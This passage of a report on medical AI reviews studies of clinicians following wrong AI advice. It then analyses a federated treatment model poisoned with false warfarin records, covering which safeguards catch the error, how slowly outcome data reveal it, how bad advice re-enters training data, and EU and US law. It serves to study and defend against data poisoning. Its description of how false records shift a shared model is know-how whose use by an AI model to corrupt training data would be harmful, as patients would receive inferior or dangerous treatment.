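Researchers have studied acceptance far more than the other steps. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, 12 of them with advice from a simulated model. In a third of those 12, the top suggestion was a drug that five specialists had rated a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

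Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug that the specialists rated best, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. The average score was 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. The clinicians were about equally confident in all three conditions, so they could not have used their own confidence to detect wrong advice.

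Familiarity with machine learning did not protect clinicians either. Those who knew nothing about it chose the model's suggestion 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. But accuracy fell as familiarity rose, so those who chose the suggestion less often were not simply better at spotting errors.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a larger study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, asked clinicians to diagnose nine cases of acute respiratory failure with AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the participants worked in 13 US states, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. An ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the biased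 models lowered it by 11.3 points, according to Patient Safety Learning (2023).

Those studies predate today's language models, but a more recent trial also found a large effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

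The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. But the trial had no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from correct advice raising the first group's scores.

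#### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Whether physicians accept advice depends heavily on how wrong it looks. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested extreme errors under the most realistic conditions of these studies. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI system. For two of the six patients, the advice was a gross overdose or underdose.

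The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion as rejections, as the abstract does, raises the figure to 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of unsafe may have made the errors easier to catch. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. Doctors on real wards are under more time pressure.

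Other staff can weaken a physician's check on unsafe recommendations. In one unsafe case per physician, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, and two junior doctors agreed to allow a recommendation they had previously stopped.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on less extreme errors. The researchers gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult written cases with real model output. The model ranked 12 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs by predicted risk of death, and five sepsis experts judged which choices were optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice and withheld the advice in one case.

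| Advice shown | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did much better than the recommendations. When the advice was poor, they often moved one step away from it, for example to a slightly different dose, which was usually an improvement. This is the best evidence that clinicians can repair bad advice instead of just accepting or rejecting it. But no format for presenting the advice produced a statistically significant change from unaided decisions, and the errors were a model's ordinary mistakes, not ones chosen by an attacker. A small change in dose also can't correct a wrong choice between two drugs.

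The same experiment helps to estimate $p_a$. Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases when they had seen it and in 8.0% when they had not. Only this increase of about 19 percentage points counts as harm from the model, because the other physicians would have chosen the plan anyway. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

Plausible errors are much harder to resist. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians that an AI system had classified patients with an invented disease as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were false. Each physician decided, for each of 60 patients, whether to treat them and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

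| | Drug that worked equally for everyone (105 physicians) | Drug that did nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 out of 100 | 67.6 out of 100 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51 out of 100 | 47.2 out of 100 |
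| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and rated the drug accordingly, even though their own patients' recoveries contradicted the labels. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug worked. That experiment is the closest to a poisoned model recommending a plausible but inferior drug. Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients. They add that deferring to the system may have been reasonable at first. On a real ward, however, feedback is slower and less clear than in this experiment.

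Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Oversight can work well against a model's ordinary mistakes. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, and cardiologists who supervised the model caught most of them. Many of these fabrications were mild or easy to check, such as a scan finding that did not appear in the report.

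#### Why explanations offer little protection

Several of these studies tested whether explaining recommendations helps clinicians spot the bad ones. Explanations did not offset the harm from Jabbour and colleagues' biased models. In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of the patient characteristics behind it, which was significantly worse than with no advice. However, the differences between types of explanation were not significant, so the study is stronger evidence that explanations fail to protect against wrong advice than that they add to the harm.

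Eye-tracking in the simulated ward suggests one reason. Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not spend more time on its explanations or look back at the chart or monitor to investigate. The eye-tracking covered only half of the 38 physicians. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans gained little from explanations, even though the advice was generally useful. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%.

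False training data can also make an accurate explanation misleading. For the poisoned warfarin model, an accurate explanation would list the patient's variant as one reason for the 30 mg dose. A doctor would expect the variant to affect the dose, so the explanation would make the error look more credible. To reveal the error, the explanation would have to include the records behind the dose, which the other hospitals cannot release.

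### Safeguards outside the learned model

A hospital can add checks that do not depend on the federation's data. The table compares a gross overdose with a plausible but less effective drug.

| Safeguard | Gross overdose | Plausible but inferior drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hard dose limit | Catches it if the dose exceeds the limit | Misses it |
| Interaction and contraindication rules | Usually miss it | Catch it only if the drug is unsafe for that patient |
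| Comparison with a locally trained model | Catches it | May catch it if the hospital has many similar patients |
| Subgroup tests on outside data | Catch it | Can catch it if the data include outcomes under both drugs |
| Silent trial | Catches it | Reveals disagreement with doctors, but not who is right |
| Staged release | Limits the number of patients exposed | Limits exposure, but may end before anyone notices |
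| Return to an earlier version | Stops it after discovery | Stops it after discovery |

A hard dose limit is the simplest protection against a large error, but the limit has to depend on the patient. In the most damaging warfarin attack, a patient who needed 30 mg would have received about 72 mg, which is below a general limit of 100 mg. The carriers' false dose of 30 mg is the average for all patients, so no general limit could stop it. Limiting carriers to a starting dose of 25 mg would stop it, but the hospital would have to base that limit on evidence from outside the federation.

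Rules about interactions and contraindications work the same way. In the antidepressant study, a rule could have flagged venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease. Abtahi and colleagues favour building such rules into the model, so that it flags contraindicated combinations for review. They cite a diabetes model of this kind that was up to 80.5% accurate, but this measured prediction, not resistance to false data. Neither approach helps if both drugs are safe for the patient but one works less well.

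#### Comparing models

A hospital can also train a small model on its own records and investigate when its recommendations differ from the shared model's. This check is more reliable when the hospital has more relevant patients. Suppose individual doses have a standard deviation of 10 mg. With 20 carriers, the standard error of their average dose is 2.2 mg, so an error of 10 mg stands out clearly. With two carriers, the standard error is 7.1 mg, and the same difference could easily be chance.

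Abtahi and colleagues propose a more elaborate comparison called MEDLEY. It runs several models with different designs, suppliers or training dates and shows clinicians where they disagree, instead of merging their outputs into one answer. The hospital first measures the normal rate of disagreement, then looks for unusual increases, especially those that affect a single group of patients or appear suddenly. Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases.

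The warfarin example shows why the grouping matters. If models normally disagree on 4% of 5,000 patients a year, a hospital network would expect 200 disagreements. If they also disagreed on every carrier, the total would rise to about 296, or 5.9%, which could look like a change in patient mix. Among carriers alone, the rate would rise from 4% to 100%.

MEDLEY's designers say it has not been validated for detecting poisoning. They have not measured how much computing it needs, how often it raises false alarms or how much work it adds for clinicians. The comparison also relies on the models having different weaknesses. If ten hospitals adapt the same shared model, all ten adapted models could recommend the same wrong dose. Earlier versions would contain the error too if the false records had been there from the start.

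#### Testing before and during release

A test is stronger if its data come from a source outside the federation, such as a clinical trial, a disease registry or another hospital, because no participant can then have supplied false records for both training and testing. The hospital testing the model still has to check the results for different groups of patients separately. Sivaraman and colleagues first evaluated their sepsis model on 6,928 past patients using weighted importance sampling, an off-policy method that rates a policy from old records. Overall, the model's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions on a scale that combined survival with changes in illness severity.

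The model lost its advantage in complex cases, scoring 2.98 points lower than the doctors among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. That result alone could have been due to chance, but the 6-point gap between these patients and the rest was statistically significant. Nobody had poisoned the model. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would still have approved it for these complex cases, where doctors most needed help.

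In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. Researchers compare its recommendations with what the doctors did. They would notice a recommendation for twice the usual dose within days. If the model recommended an inferior drug, they would see only that its choice differed from the doctors', and they would need outcomes from comparable patients on both drugs to judge which was better. A silent trial also cannot measure how clinicians respond to the advice. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when a hospital used it.

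After a silent trial, the federation could release the model at one hospital before the others. If each of the ten hospitals starts 500 patients on warfarin a year, three months at one hospital would expose 125 patients instead of 1,250. A gross overdose would be noticeable among 125 patients, but only two or three of them would be carriers. The federation could compare the new and old versions properly by randomly assigning patients to one or the other, though this would require ethical approval and many more patients.

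The federation can quickly return to an earlier version of the model if it has kept one. It must choose a version from before the false data arrived, which may be difficult if nobody knows when that was. It also needs a list of the patients who received advice from the faulty version, because a patient may still be taking the wrong drug months later.

### Why outcomes reveal harm slowly

If a plausible error gets through these checks, the remaining evidence is what happens to patients. Suppose serious bleeding rises from 3% to 4% of patients on warfarin. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups, before and after the change:

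$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.03 and $p_2$ is 0.04. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is about 5,300 patients in each group.

Ten hospitals that together start 5,000 patients a year on treatment would need nearly 13 months of new patients to detect the error, plus time for bleeds to occur and for staff to record them. By then, the error would have caused about 53 extra bleeds. A single hospital with 500 patients a year would need more than ten years. If the hospitals already knew from long experience that the normal rate was exactly 3%, about 2,500 patients would be enough, but this assumes the mix of patients had not changed, since an older group would also bleed more.

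The error in carriers' doses is much harder to detect. With the assumptions used earlier, it raises their rate of serious bleeding from 3% to 4.8%. Detecting this increase would take about 1,800 carriers before the change and 1,800 after it, but the ten hospitals treat only 100 a year. The rate for all patients would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. Under these assumptions, outcome monitoring would in effect never find the error, consistent with the long detection times Abtahi and colleagues estimated for attacks on rare groups.

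Hospitals should monitor early warning signs for each genotype instead of waiting for bleeds, because these signs can reveal an excessive dose much sooner. Suppose 20% of carriers normally have an INR above the target range in the first few weeks, and the excessive dose raises this to 40%. About 80 carriers in each group, or roughly ten months of patients, would be enough to detect the difference. Large dose corrections by doctors would be another useful signal.

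An inferior antidepressant gives no such signal. Only about 42% to 53% of patients respond to the drug they are given under the usual trial-and-error approach, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*. A failure is therefore unremarkable, and the doctor tries another drug. If a bad recommendation lowered the response rate from 50% to 45%, detecting the change would take about 1,560 patients in each group, so an individual doctor would have almost no chance of noticing.

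### How bad advice becomes training data

When the federation retrains its model, the new records include patients whom doctors treated on the old model's advice. These records correctly describe the treatment each patient received, but they can still reinforce the old model's error.

In the warfarin example, half of the recorded carriers are false and have a dose of 40 mg. Suppose the hospitals record the dose that a patient first received, doctors accept the model's dose for 60% of carriers and give the other 40% the correct 20 mg, and each retraining uses only new records with the same mix. If the current model's error is $e$, the next one's is

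$$e_{\text{next}} = 0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 0.6\,e$$

The left-hand term comes from the false records and the other from the honest hospitals. The error starts at 10 mg, rises to 13 mg after one retraining and settles at about 14.3 mg. The model then recommends 34.3 mg for carriers. If the dishonest hospital were expelled, the recommended dose would fall to 28.6 mg after the next retraining, then to 25.1 mg and 23.1 mg. The decline would be gradual because the honest hospitals' records now contain the error too, although an auditor would find nothing false in them.

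Hospitals can prevent most of this by recording the stable dose that each patient reached after repeated INR tests. Accurate records will then show 20 mg, whatever dose the model first recommended. Some researchers have built models that predict the warfarin dose at discharge from hospital. These models could be more exposed to the problem if patients leave before their dose has settled.

No test corrects a wrong treatment choice the way the INR can correct a wrong warfarin dose. The first experiment by Vinas and colleagues shows how patient records could even seem to confirm a false label. The drug worked equally well for everyone, but physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A model trained on these records would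 link the label to recovery, although the difference arose only because the labeled patients got the drug more often.

A model that compared treated with untreated patients who had the same label would find the true benefit of 50 points for both labels. This works only while doctors still treat some patients against the advice. If they almost always followed it, few "barely sensitive" patients would receive the drug, and a handful of new false records about them could reverse the estimate, as in the example of the ten false deaths.

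Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording what the model recommended, which version they used and whether the clinician followed the advice. The next model's developers could then compare patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians did not. They could also test the new model on records that predate the old one's use. Where doctors do not know which of two drugs is better, randomly assigning some patients to one or the other would provide evidence that the model had not influenced.

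### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate their training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components. If a system continues to learn in use, developers must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, the feedback described above. The article does not prescribe a method, so a federation could choose among robust aggregation, audits and other defences.

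The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety laws, including many medical devices. A federated model that recommends drugs or doses would normally fall under the later date, including for Article 10, which requires training data to be as free of errors as possible. A company that coordinates a federation would find it hard to show that its training data meets this requirement, because it cannot see the records.

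Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation still applies. It generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a device, and requires clinical evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. Hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, as long as they don't transfer them to another legal entity. A model that ten separate hospitals build and share would fit this exemption poorly.

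The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should address. It is unclear whether the agency has issued a final version, but FDA guidance contains nonbinding recommendations either way. The agency has finalised separate guidance that lets a manufacturer describe in advance how it will retrain and test a model. A federation could use such a plan to require every new version to pass the same subgroup tests before release.

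US device law does not cover some software for clinicians. One condition for this exclusion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on it. Such review may give little protection against false training data, because explanations rarely helped clinicians reject bad advice in the experiments, and a doctor at one hospital cannot review another hospital's records.

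#### Who answers for another hospital's data

An injured patient would probably first bring a claim against the doctor or hospital that provided the treatment. In most legal systems, the doctor would be judged by what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who followed a recommendation for a gross overdose would have difficulty defending that decision, but following an approved system's recommendation of a plausible drug might not be negligent, so the injured patient could have no claim against the doctor. The hospital could still be at fault if it had ignored warnings or skipped tests that others considered standard.

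The manufacturer is a more promising defendant in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, so the patient would not have to identify the dishonest hospital. The manufacturer could try to recover the money from that hospital. If the hospitals built the model jointly without a company, it may be unclear which of them counts as the manufacturer. American law varies by state, and courts there have not settled when software counts as a product.

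A direct claim against the hospital that supplied the false records would be much harder. The patient would have to show that the records were false, that they changed the shared model and that this change altered the treatment. Retraining the model without that hospital's data could provide evidence that the records changed the model, but only if the federation had kept the necessary logs and updates. The hospital might argue that it was itself the victim of an employee, a patient or an intruder. The outcome would then depend on whether its checks had been reasonable.

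No court appears to have decided who is liable when false data in a federated model leads to a patient being harmed. The members of a federation can settle part of this question by contract, for instance by requiring each hospital to vouch for its records, report suspected falsification and cover the costs that its false data cause. Such a contract would determine which member pays, but it could not take away the patient's right to sue.
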